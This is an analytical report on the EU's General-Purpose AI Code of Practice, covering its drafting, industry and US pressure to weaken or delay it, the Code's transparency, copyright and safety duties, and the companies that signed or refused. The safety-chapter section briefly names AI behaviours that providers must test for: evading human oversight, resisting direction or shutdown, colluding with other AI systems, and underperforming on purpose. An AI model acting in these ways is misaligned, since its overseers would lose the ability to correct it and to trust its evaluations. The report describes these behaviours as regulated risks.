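# The Future of Life Institute on the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and its signatories

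## How the Code was drafted, and who pressed to weaken or delay it

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook for companies that develop large AI models and offer them in the European Union. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025 to accompany the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can do a wide range of tasks, and other firms can build it into their own products. A "provider", under the Act, is a company or body that develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market. A provider that signs the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises providers.

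The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit founded in 2014 that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, took part in drafting the Code and has commented publicly on the result. FLI's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists offices in California, Brussels, London and Washington. Risto Uuk, its head of European policy and research, is the public face of its Brussels work on the Act. According to FLI's profile, *Risto Uuk*, he helped shape the Act's provisions on GPAI models. He also writes a newsletter on the Act with more than 50,000 subscribers, and FLI runs a website with the text of the law and a tool for checking compliance. According to FLI's *Finances* page, it takes no money from AI companies or governments, is funded largely by a 2021 gift from the programmer Vitalik Buterin, and spent about $46 million in 2025.

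FLI opposed relying on voluntary rules before the Code was drafted. In late 2023 Germany, France and Italy proposed exempting foundation models, as GPAI models were then called, from the Act and relying on codes of conduct instead. In *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023), FLI objected that companies could choose which rules to follow or withdraw altogether, as X had withdrawn from the EU's disinformation code. Legislators settled on binding duties, with a voluntary code to supply the details, so FLI's staff could later defend the Code without contradicting their 2023 position.

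### The law behind the Code

Under Article 53 of the Act, every provider of a GPAI model has four main duties. It must document the model's training, testing and evaluation and give the documents to the AI Office on request. It must give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect rightsholders' opt-outs from data mining. It must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

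A model poses "systemic risk" if it is capable enough to endanger society at large, and the Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55, which FLI reproduces on its website, adds duties for the providers of such models. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. They must also report serious incidents and keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure.

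A compliance department could not work from this text alone, because neither article lists the risks to test for, sets a limit on acceptable risk, or defines "adequate". *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition* (Haeck, 2025) traces the gap to timing. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and legislators added rules for GPAI models late in the negotiations, leaving the hardest questions to codes of practice. Article 56 set 2 May 2025 as the deadline for the codes. If none was ready or adequate by 2 August 2025, the Commission could write common rules itself, without any company's consent. A provider that does not sign the Code must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

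The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission explained in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) that the AI Office could enforce them against new models from 2 August 2026, and that providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

### Ten months of drafting

Drafting began in September 2024. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to chair four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk. The chairs included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Nearly 1,000 participants could comment, including AI companies, national governments, academics, rightsholders and digital rights groups.

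Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) dates the three drafts to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. Participants had until 28 November to comment on the first, and the chairs conceded in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the short interval had limited them mainly to clarifying and adding detail. Comments on the third draft closed on 30 March, a month before the legal deadline.

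The Commission missed it. According to FLI's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, the Commission attributed the delay to several participants' requests for more time to engage. CCIA, a lobby group for large technology companies, told Haeck that the drafters had lost months on proposals outside the Act's agreed scope, including one that legislators had explicitly rejected.

By then a dispute had broken out over who was influencing the drafters. The AI Office held workshops open only to model providers. In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, published an investigation arguing that large technology companies had used this access to weaken the text. By their count, nearly half of the organisations invited to the provider workshops were US companies, while some 350 organisations from civil society, academia and European business had restricted participation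 and learned little of what the providers discussed. CCIA replied that model providers made up only 5 percent of the participants, but that figure does not address the complaint about their access.

Luca Bertuzzi, a reporter at the news service MLex, offered the better defence. He told Jahangir (2025), in *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike*, that under the Act codes of practice were always meant to be written with model providers, with others contributing. On that reading, a closed workshop is not improper in itself. The end of the process is harder to defend. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, wrote on 30 June that a few leading US companies had bilateral meetings with the Commission and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. Paul Nemitz had been a director at the Commission until he retired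 that year, and Amin Oueslati worked on AI policy at The Future Society, a think tank. They also wrote that the companies had leverage because some officials judged the Code's success by whether Big Tech signed it, so a company could bargain by withholding its signature.

### Parliament, campaigners and Washington

The third draft drew protests from opposing sides, including lawmakers who had negotiated the Act. They objected that the drafters had taken "large-scale discrimination" off the list of risks that companies must manage. Fortune (2025) reported on 26 March that they feared the EU was diluting its rules under pressure from US companies and the Trump administration. The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argues that a model can count as a systemic risk through its reach as well as its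 capabilities, and that EU case law reserves the essential rules of a subject for the legislature. It would follow that experts writing a voluntary code cannot narrow a category that the legislature defined.

Civil society participants made a related point in April, in 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants in the EUs Code* (2025). They argued that the Act obliges model providers to assess every systemic risk, whatever duties others also have, and rejected the idea that some risks are better left to the firms that build products on a model.

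On 25 April 2025, *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025) reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission and several European governments to say that the EU should not adopt the Code in its current form. The mission complained that "several elements in the code are not found in the AI Act", the same objection Meta, Google and their lobby groups had been making for months, and asked for changes "to better enable AI innovation".

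Reports differ on how far the demand went. Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* reports that the mission called the Code "excessively burdensome" and insisted on its withdrawal. PYMNTS adds that the mission asked the EU to pause the phased rollout of the whole Act until it had dealt with Washington's objections, and offered American technical experts.

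The letter had a trade threat behind it, because President Trump had signed an executive order threatening tariffs on countries that fine American technology companies. Little is known about what negotiators said about the Code in that summer's trade talks. The only reported position is Virkkunen's, that EU digital rules were not negotiable there. It comes third-hand, through FLI's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #84*, which summarised an article by Lisa Soder and Ema Prović in August 2025.

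The companies stayed in the drafting process. An AI Office official said their attitude had stayed the same after the US administration changed (Kroet, 2025, *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*). It is therefore unclear how much the American letter achieved. It reached Brussels shortly before the Commission missed its deadline, but the Commission gave another reason for the delay, and EU officials denied that industry pressure had weakened the text, as Dawn (2025) reported.

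### The calls for a pause

In June the argument shifted from the Code to the Act's timetable. On 6 June Poland formally proposed to "stop the clock" on the Act, with the support of the US Chamber of Commerce, and later that month Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a freeze. Kristersson's call prompted Johannes Schildt, founder of the Swedish health company Kry, to draft an open letter, which Sifted published on 30 June in *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025). About 30 founders and investors, including Anton Osika of the coding start-up Lovable, signed the letter and warned against "a rushed ticking time bomb". One of them, Julia Elf, told Sifted that larger firms can afford compliance departments but start-ups cannot, so the Act would increase concentration and reduce innovation. Alexandru Voica of the video company Synthesia feared that without a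 common baseline each member state would interpret the rules its own way.

A weightier letter followed three days later. The investment firm General Catalyst organised it, according to The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause*, and its signatories included the chief executives of Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI developer Mistral. The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) counts 46 executives; other outlets say about 50. The signatories asked for a two-year halt to the duties on GPAI models and on "high-risk" AI systems, meaning AI applications in sensitive fields. The high-risk duties are a separate part of the Act and were then due to apply from August 2026. In Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and 'high-risk' AI* (2025), which quotes the letter at length, Nils Rauer, a lawyer at the firm, observes that the executives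 accepted the need for regulation and were worried about legal certainty.

The companies' strongest argument is about timing. The legislators had scheduled the Code for 2 May so that providers would have three months with it before the duties applied, but providers got only 23 days. Bristows (2025) records that two more documents were missing when the letters went out. The Commission published its guidelines on the main concepts, including who counts as a provider, on 18 July, and the template for the training-data summary on 24 July, nine days before the duty to publish a summary took effect. Article 53 requires the summary to follow that template, so the law was incomplete on this point. The guidelines mattered to far more firms than the few building frontier models, because a company that adapts, or fine-tunes, somebody else's model needed to know at what point it became a provider itself.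 Bertuzzi thought there could be thousands of such companies.

Lateness of two or three months justifies a delay of the same length, though, and the executives asked for two years. They said openly that they wanted the time for "further simplification of the new rules", which is a request to change the law. Providers also faced no fines in the first year if they got something wrong.

The Commission refused at once. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 4 July that there was "no stop the clock", "no grace period" and no pause, according to Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025). But by Bertuzzi's account, officials had been offering model providers a grace period in private meetings, on condition that they signed, and the Commission more or less admitted it once the press found out. On 9 July, 52 experts, academics and organisations wrote to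 oppose any delay. EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) notes that industry, which complained of late technical standards when it demanded a pause, was mainly responsible for writing those standards.

### The reply by Caroli and Uuk

Hours before the Commission released the Code, Caroli and Uuk (2025) answered both letters in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*. Laura Caroli was a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and had spent ten years advising Brando Benifei, the Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act and one of the lawmakers who protested in March. The article is the nearest thing to an FLI position on the Code. FLI appears to have issued no institutional statement, since the key documents on its project page, *Strengthening the European Union AI Act*, stop at November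 2024. The remaining sources are its staff's articles and its newsletter, which is the weaker guide because Uuk mostly summarises other people's work in it.

The founders called the Code "incomplete" and "still being debated" on 30 June, which was accurate at the time. Caroli and Uuk reply that by 3 July participants had seen an overview of the final text at a closing plenary, and the Code's publication then settled the question in their favour. But they overstate when they conclude that "the compliance tools are ready". They say little about the guidelines and the template, which were still to come.

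They also say that the Code had already been "substantially weakened". They cite complaints from lawmakers and civil society groups but do not compare passages from the drafts. The removal of large-scale discrimination in March is one change that fits the claim, which could be tested more fully against the published text. As an answer to the companies, the claim implies that the drafters had already given them part of what they wanted. That is a fair reply to anyone asking for a softer Code, but it does not help a firm that cannot tell whether it is a provider.

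Their best legal point is that Articles 53 and 55 of the Act bind providers with or without a Code. Providers may also comply by other means, and companies had known the August 2025 date since at least June 2024. This rebuts most of the founders' complaint that "companies cannot comply with rules that don't yet exist in workable form", except as it applies to the training-data template. It doesn't answer the chief executives' request, because they knew the duties were in the Act and wanted the Act itself postponed.

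Caroli and Uuk argue in their article that the duties were not very heavy for the companies that bore the most. Only a handful of providers have models with systemic risk. Many of these had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and had published safety frameworks, which set out how they assess and reduce severe risks. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, had acknowledged that the Code largely matched best practice. This partly answers concerns about start-ups, since the strictest rules would apply to almost none of them. The argument is weaker on transparency and copyright, because those duties cover every provider and Caroli and Uuk themselves found the companies' published frameworks lacking in these areas. They thought any provider could meet these duties and attributed the shortfall to a lack of will,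 but did not estimate what compliance costs a small firm.

The warning that a company which threatens not to sign "erodes trust with regulators" applied to Meta, which had announced in February that it would not sign. Neither letter threatens a refusal in the passages the press quoted. The warning had some support as a prediction, because Regnier had promised signatories "increased trust" and a lighter administrative burden. Bertuzzi described the same offer as a list of good guys and a list of bad guys, and added that the Commission had not enforced its other digital laws very forcefully. If companies expected enforcement to stay weak, and if the Commission needed their signatures as badly as Nemitz and Oueslati believed, threatening not to sign could work to the companies' advantage.

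The executives had said in their letters that a pause would reassure investors, but Caroli and Uuk say that it would undermine legal certainty, deter investment and penalise the companies that had prepared in good faith. Neither side offers figures. The point about early movers is sound, since a firm that has paid for compliance loses ground to one that waited, but the article names no such firm. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive and one of the signatories, had said three months earlier that regulation was not Europe's problem, and Caroli and Uuk take this as a sign that the debate had slid into "propaganda". The earlier remark is embarrassing for Mensch, but it isn't evidence about the other 45 signatories.

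Caroli and Uuk's largest omission is the second half of the executives' request, which concerned high-risk systems. They mention that the letter covered these systems, but argue almost entirely about GPAI models. Most of the companies listed in RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* are banks, manufacturers, retailers and software firms, which are more likely to run high-risk systems than to train large models. The executives later got much of what they wanted on high-risk systems. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for these systems, with those for stand-alone systems moved to December 2027. The starting date for the GPAI rules is still 2 August 2025 in the amended Article 113.

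## What the published Code requires

The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters follow Article 53 of the Act and are meant for every provider of a GPAI model. The safety and security chapter follows Article 55, concerns only providers of models with systemic risk, and contains 10 of the Code's 12 commitments.

### Transparency

Signatories must have documentation for each model ready when they put it on the EU market. The transparency chapter in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) includes a Model Documentation Form, which covers the model's design and size, its licence and intended uses, the training process and data, and the computing power and energy used in training. Most answers are figures, ticked boxes or short descriptions. The recommended lengths of the written answers add up to about 3,000 words.

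The form marks each item for the AI Office, for national authorities or for "downstream" firms that build on the model. All three can learn the model's basic architecture and the types of data used to develop it. Only the AI Office can get the exact number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), while the others get a range. Downstream firms also receive technical instructions for using the model and learn the broad sources of its data, such as web crawling or user data. They get no information on energy use or the computing power used in training, and no detailed description of how the provider obtained and selected the data. The provider must give downstream firms their part without being asked and must supply, within 14 days, any further information they need. The authorities get theirs only when the AI Office requests particular items and states its legal grounds. Providers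 must keep old versions of the completed form until ten years after the model's release.

The public gets contact details. Beyond that, the Code only encourages signatories to consider publishing some of the file.

### Copyright

A signatory must write one copyright policy for all its models on the EU market and assign responsibility for carrying it out. Most of the detail concerns web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training. They may not bypass paywalls or other access controls, and they must skip websites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent, commercial-scale infringers. They must also follow robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists the pages crawlers should not visit. They must follow other machine-readable opt-outs if a standards body has adopted them, or if they are widely used and have been broadly agreed in talks at EU level.

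Signatories must build technical safeguards against output that unlawfully reproduces protected training material, and forbid infringing uses in their terms. Open-source providers warn against such uses in their documentation instead. Rightsholders can complain electronically to a designated contact, and the provider must act within a "reasonable time" unless the complaint is manifestly unfounded or repeats one it has already answered. Following the chapter does not amount to complying with copyright law, and courts still decide whether a provider has complied.

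The Future of Life Institute's plain-language guide, *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), makes these two chapters look stricter than they are. According to the guide, documentation must follow the standard form, and search engine operators must ensure that opting out of AI training does not harm a site's indexing. The Code makes the form optional as long as the provider records the same information, and it only encourages search engine operators to protect indexing. Publishers who fear that opting out will reduce their search traffic therefore have less protection than the guide suggests.

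### The safety chapter, followed through one release

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out steps that lead to a decision on whether to release a model. Suppose a company is training a model using more than 10^25 operations. It notifies the Commission on 1 February 2027, as the Act requires, and plans to release the model on 1 June.

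By 1 March the company must have approved a safety and security framework, and it must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The framework describes how the company will assess and reduce systemic risks. It defines "risk tiers", the levels of capability at which a model becomes more dangerous, and specifies the safeguards for each tier. It must also include an estimate of when the company will have a model that passes the highest tier it has reached so far. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has released a framework document with this structure into the public domain (METR, 2025).

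Next the company identifies the risks. Every provider must consider four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that the model makes easier or worse
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of high-stakes decision-makers

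The company must then look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The chapter lists features that could cause them, such as an ability to evade human oversight or a tendency to collude with other AI systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that several of these features closely match the problems of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, although the chapter applies to models.

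For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how harm could occur and tests the model against them. A weak test can make a dangerous model look safe, so the testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the attackers in the scenarios could. They must also reduce the chance that the model underperforms on purpose, and try to break the company's own safeguards. Under the chapter, 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations. The company uses the results to estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, in numbers or in words such as "moderate".

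The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. For example, its highest biological tier might be a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, and the test results might fall just short of that tier. The company must add a safety margin, because the tests may have missed something and users may defeat the safeguards. If the model reaches the tier once the margin is added, the company must not go ahead. It has to add safeguards or restrict the release, and then repeat the assessment, starting with identifying the risks.

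The Code's weak point is that each company decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. Like Article 55, the Code sets no limit. Beyond what Article 55 requires, the company must set its criteria in writing, make its tiers measurable and justify them to a regulator. This makes it harder to change the criteria unnoticed when a launch is close. But two companies could test equally dangerous models, reach opposite decisions and both comply with the Code, unless the AI Office challenges one of their justifications.

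The safeguards must hold up against deliberate attack. The chapter offers examples rather than a fixed list, including filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and giving access to vetted users first.

The company must also protect the model's weights (its parameters), since a thief who copied them could run the model without its safeguards. It must name the attackers it intends to keep out, including at a minimum insiders and an outside group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access. The required precautions include encrypting the weights, keeping a register of every copy and running background checks on staff with access to the weights. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

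The company must give the AI Office its Model Report by 1 June. In the report, the company describes the model and its safeguards, gives all the relevant test results with at least five random samples from each evaluation, explains in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, and states what would make that reasoning fail. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may submit the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it sends an interim version with its reasons for release without delay. Nothing in the chapter requires the company to wait for the AI Office's approval.

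Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. A company doesn't need them if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model that meets the Code's conditions for a safe reference. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk, so a company's most capable model yet could hardly qualify. The company may also go ahead without evaluators if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still failed to appoint anyone qualified. It must then count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty in its decision. A 20-day search and a 20-day evaluation take eight weeks, so the company in the example should start looking by early April. This second exception is easier to abuse because the company runs the search, but the company has to justify the result in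 its report.

Inside the company, different people must hold four responsibilities: overseeing risk management, managing risks day to day, monitoring that work, and assuring the board that it is adequate. The safest way to comply is to give the monitoring role to an executive who does not also run research or products. In October 2026 the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offered a detailed checklist for this measure, which it found needed more clarification than any other in the commitment.

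After release, the company monitors how people use the model and gives selected outside evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. It updates the report at least every six months if the model has changed and is still among its most capable. When the company learns that the model was involved in a serious incident, its first report is due within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental rights law. It then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

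### Was the text weakened?

The best available way to test Caroli and Uuk's claim that the Code was "substantially weakened" is to compare the final text with the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025), the last version before the American government and the chief executives intervened. Freshfields made this comparison, and the law firm Slaughter and May described the draft's copyright duties.

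| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety commitments | 16 | 10 | Mostly merged |
| Risks to fundamental rights | Optional | Providers must draw on them when listing possible risks | Somewhat firmer |
| Outside work before release | Risk assessments, including model evaluations | Model evaluations | Narrower |
| Public summaries on safety | Where necessary to assess and reduce risk | The same, with an exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models | Weaker |
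| Security of weights | At least level SL3 on a scale by RAND, a research organisation | A goal that the provider defines, above a minimum | Weaker |
| Retaliation against workers who report risks | A commitment not to retaliate | An example of a healthy risk culture | Weaker |
| Role of risk findings in the release decision | They "inform" it | The provider decides on the basis of them | Firmer |
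| Copyright | "Best efforts" | Unqualified commitments | Firmer |
| Training data from third parties | Reasonable efforts to learn whether crawlers respected robots.txt | No equivalent duty | Cut |
| Incident records | Kept for three years | Kept for five years | Firmer |

The number of safety commitments fell from 16 in the draft to ten in the final Code, mostly because the drafters merged or moved requirements. For example, they folded the yearly framework review into the commitment to have a framework, and moved outside evaluation into an appendix. Freshfields calls this consolidation rather than removal, which is right except on retaliation. The draft's plain promise against retaliation became one item in a list of seven "indicators". EU whistleblower law still applies, so the change probably matters most for staff outside Europe, where many of the largest developers are based.

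Dropping the RAND standard changed less than it appears, because the final text still requires providers to plan for the attackers SL3 is meant to protect against, who are well-resourced but don't work for a state. But the change removed an external benchmark that the AI Office could have held providers to, along with the draft's commitment to aim for higher levels later.

Civil society groups got part of what they wanted on the list of risks. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), objected that the draft's main list left out bias, discrimination and privacy, although the Act's recitals name them. A joint letter that CDT (2025) also published warned that outside assessors would examine only the risks the provider had identified. The final Code added none of the missing risks to its four compulsory ones. Providers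 must now at least consider discrimination and privacy when they draw up their lists, but if they conclude that either is not systemic for their model, no outsider has to test for it. The final text also requires a systemic risk to be linked to a model's most advanced capabilities and treats the model's reach only as a contributing factor, contrary to the lawmakers who had argued in March that reach could be enough.

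The requirement for outside evaluation was "fiercely contested" in the last round of drafting, according to the think tank interface (2025). The published Code kept the requirement but narrowed it. Outsiders would have assessed systemic risk as a whole under the draft, but now they must run tests, and the company alone must judge what the results mean for the decision to release.

The important cuts to public disclosure came earlier. In March, CAIDP, a digital policy group that took part in the drafting, complained that the transparency chapter would require providers to publicly disclose only their contact details, which is still the case. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models, wrote in its comments, *EU AI Act*, that the third draft's general transparency commitments were "severely diminished" from the previous version, though it had considered some of them redundant for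 open-source models. That draft also dropped the performance indicators that would have measured whether signatories kept their commitments.

Caroli and Uuk were therefore right about the drafting as a whole, but "substantially" is too strong for the final four months, when the copyright chapter and the rule on release became firmer. The drafters removed the indicators, reduced transparency and downgraded discrimination before Washington's April letter and the executives' July letter, so the letters cannot explain those cuts, though pressure from companies during the earlier rounds could.

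### Other verdicts on the text

CCIA, the technology lobby group, said that the Code placed a disproportionate burden on providers. This is hard to accept for the transparency form, since a company that has trained a model should already have most of the answers. The complaint is more plausible for the safety chapter, which requires signatories to keep a framework, a report and a monitoring programme up to date for years. Much of this work must be "state of the art", a standard that rises as the field advances. The Commission replies that signing means less paperwork than proving compliance by other methods. This is relevant to a company choosing how to comply, but it doesn't address the objection that the duties themselves are too heavy. Caroli and Uuk's point that the strictest duties fall on only a few companies is a better reply, and the Code also lets smaller companies submit less detailed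 reports.

Safety researchers were more favourable. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, praised the Code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest statement yet of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models, and thought it might influence practice elsewhere. The Code deserves this praise more for its procedure than for its substance, because a regulator can check whether a company tested for loss of control and reported the results, but has no common threshold for judging how much of that risk is too much.

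Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, correctly complained that the public would not learn how much energy training consumes. Providers enter the figure in megawatt-hours on the documentation form, but only the authorities can obtain it, on request, and a provider may enter "N/A" if its computing supplier withholds the information needed for an estimate. For running the model after training, providers report only the amount of computation on a sample task, not the energy used. The drafters had limited room because the Act treats energy use as part of the technical documentation that providers show to the AI Office. They could have specifically encouraged providers to publish this figure, but a duty to publish it would have gone beyond the Act, as the American government and the companies were already accusing the Code of doing.

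## Who signed, who refused, and what signing changes

### What a signature does in law

On 1 August 2025, a day before the duties took effect, the Commission issued an opinion that the Code is adequate under Article 56(6) of the AI Act. The Commission says the AI Board, which represents the member states, assessed the Code separately and agreed. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* describes the Code as non-binding, and Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, notes that it remains open to review and adaptation. Following the Code is an accepted way for a provider to show that it meets Articles 53 and 55, but the opinion does not establish whether any particular company has followed it.

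To sign the Code, a senior executive sends the AI Office a form. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives no deadline for signing and says a signatory can withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, and signatories can then decide whether to sign the new text.

The company in the earlier example, which plans to release a model with systemic risk on 1 June 2027, would face these two positions:

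| | If it signs | If it does not sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duties under Articles 53 and 55 | Apply in full | Apply in full |
| Showing compliance | It follows the Code | It reports its own measures and explains why they are enough |
| Focus of the AI Office | Whether the company keeps to the Code | Whether the company's own measures meet each duty |
| Requests for information and access to the model | Probably fewer | Probably more, throughout the model's life |
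| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3 percent of annual turnover, whichever is higher | The same |
| Signatory Taskforce | It may join | It may not |

A company that doesn't sign the Code still cannot ignore it. The Commission suggests that the company explain its own measures through a "gap analysis", which compares them with the Code's. The company would therefore have to work through the same text as a signatory and defend every departure from it.

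Signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller penalties, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. Article 101 of the Act partly supports this, because it requires the Commission to consider commitments made in codes of practice when it sets a fine.

The Taskforce gives signatories a forum with the regulator. According to *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (Werner, 2026), the AI Office chairs it, most signatories have joined, and members may comment on guidance on applying the Code. The AI Office must still hold its public consultations, so members get an additional chance to comment but cannot veto the guidance.

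The European Commission also put in writing the grace period that officials had offered in private. Its question-and-answer page on the final Code promised that in the first year the Commission would not "reproach" signatories for violating the Act if they hadn't yet carried out every commitment. The *General FAQ* is more cautious, stating that the AI Office would "not necessarily" treat such a company as having broken its commitments. The promise, which has now expired, protected signatories less than it seems, because the AI Office could not fine anyone before 2 August 2026.

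Adherence to the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act, according to the Code's own text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. A company could follow every step of the safety chapter but set its own limit for acceptable risk too high, and so fail in its duty under Article 55 to reduce that risk. Signatories can also still face questions from the Commission, which has asked OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, about recent safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

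### The companies that signed

Mistral announced its decision to sign in the week of publication. It called the rules "manageable", according to a Politico report cited in Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires*. A week earlier, its chief executive had signed the letter asking for a two-year halt to the same rules. The two positions are compatible, because a company can want a law postponed and still prefer the easiest way to comply with it. But Mistral's remark weakens the letter's case as it applied to GPAI models, because the largest developers could hardly call the rules unworkable if a French company far smaller than Google could manage them.

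OpenAI had said it would sign once the Code was ready. A year later, shortly before enforcement began, it published an account of how its safety, security and transparency work matched the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

OpenAI also tried to make its signature count outside Europe. In August 2025 it wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, arguing against a patchwork of state AI laws. According to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter, it asked the state to treat developers of the most advanced models as compliant with California's requirements if they had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed a parallel framework such as the Code. There is a reasonable case for sparing companies duplicate paperwork, especially as Transformer described SB 53, the main Californian bill of that summer, as an even lighter version of the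 Code. But the request would have given a signature more force in California than in the EU, where signatories still have to show that they keep their commitments. As the newsletter summarises it, OpenAI's proposal would have accepted the signature itself as grounds for compliance.

Nanna-Louize Linde, Microsoft's vice-president for European government affairs, wrote that the company was signing to build further trust in its models and that the Act "would benefit from simplification", TechInformed reported.

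Google announced on 30 July that it would sign, with more reservations. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, welcomed the final version in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* as an improvement on the early drafts, but feared that the Act and the Code would slow AI development and deployment in Europe. He thought this could happen if the rules diverged from the EU's existing copyright law, delayed approvals or forced companies to reveal trade secrets.

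The concern about trade secrets is the weakest of these. Firms that build on a model see only a range for its size, and only the AI Office receives the most sensitive details. "Approvals" is also an odd word, because a signatory doesn't need the AI Office's permission to release a model, though outside testing can add weeks to a launch. Walker has a better case on copyright, because the Code's rules on pirate websites and on a model's output are more specific than anything in Article 53.

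Anthropic and Amazon signed in time for the first official list. Both had joined the Seoul safety commitments the year before, but Meta and xAI had too, so earlier safety promises do not explain a company's decision on the Code. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) suggests that many companies signed, despite their protests, to avoid the risk of non-compliance or reputational damage. No company put it this way, but the inference fits Google's statement well.

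TechInformed noted in August 2025 that no Chinese companies had signed the Code, and none of the large ones had joined by September 2026. The Act still binds Chinese companies that offer models in the EU, but if they haven't signed, the AI Office has no commitments to check and has to start from whatever they choose to report.

### Meta's refusal

Meta had warned in February 2025 that it would not sign, and confirmed it on 18 July. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". According to Kroet, in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, he said that the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also sided with the European chief executives who had asked for a pause. Kaplan does not name any specific measure in the remarks Kroet quotes, so both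 charges have to be tested against the Code as a whole.

Kaplan's complaint about uncertainty was partly true when he made it. The Commission published its guidelines only that day, the training-data template was still missing, and nobody had yet found the Code adequate. A company that signed then could not be sure its signature would count. All three matters were settled within two weeks, but Meta still did not sign.

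Some uncertainty will always remain, whether or not a company signs. A signatory publicly accepts commitments with terms such as "state of the art" and "reasonable time", and the AI Office will decide in practice what they mean. Because adhering to the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance with the Act, the signatory may also have to show that it meets the Act's own terms. Meta refused to sign, but Article 55 of the Act is vaguer than the Code, so Meta has to work out for itself how to comply and persuade the regulator to accept its answer.

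The second charge is the same one the US mission made in April. The Commission replies that the Code "does not impose obligations" and only helps providers meet duties they already have. This is formally correct, since nobody has to sign, but incomplete, because the Commission also suggests that companies that haven't signed measure themselves against the Code. A demanding Code can therefore raise the standard for everyone.

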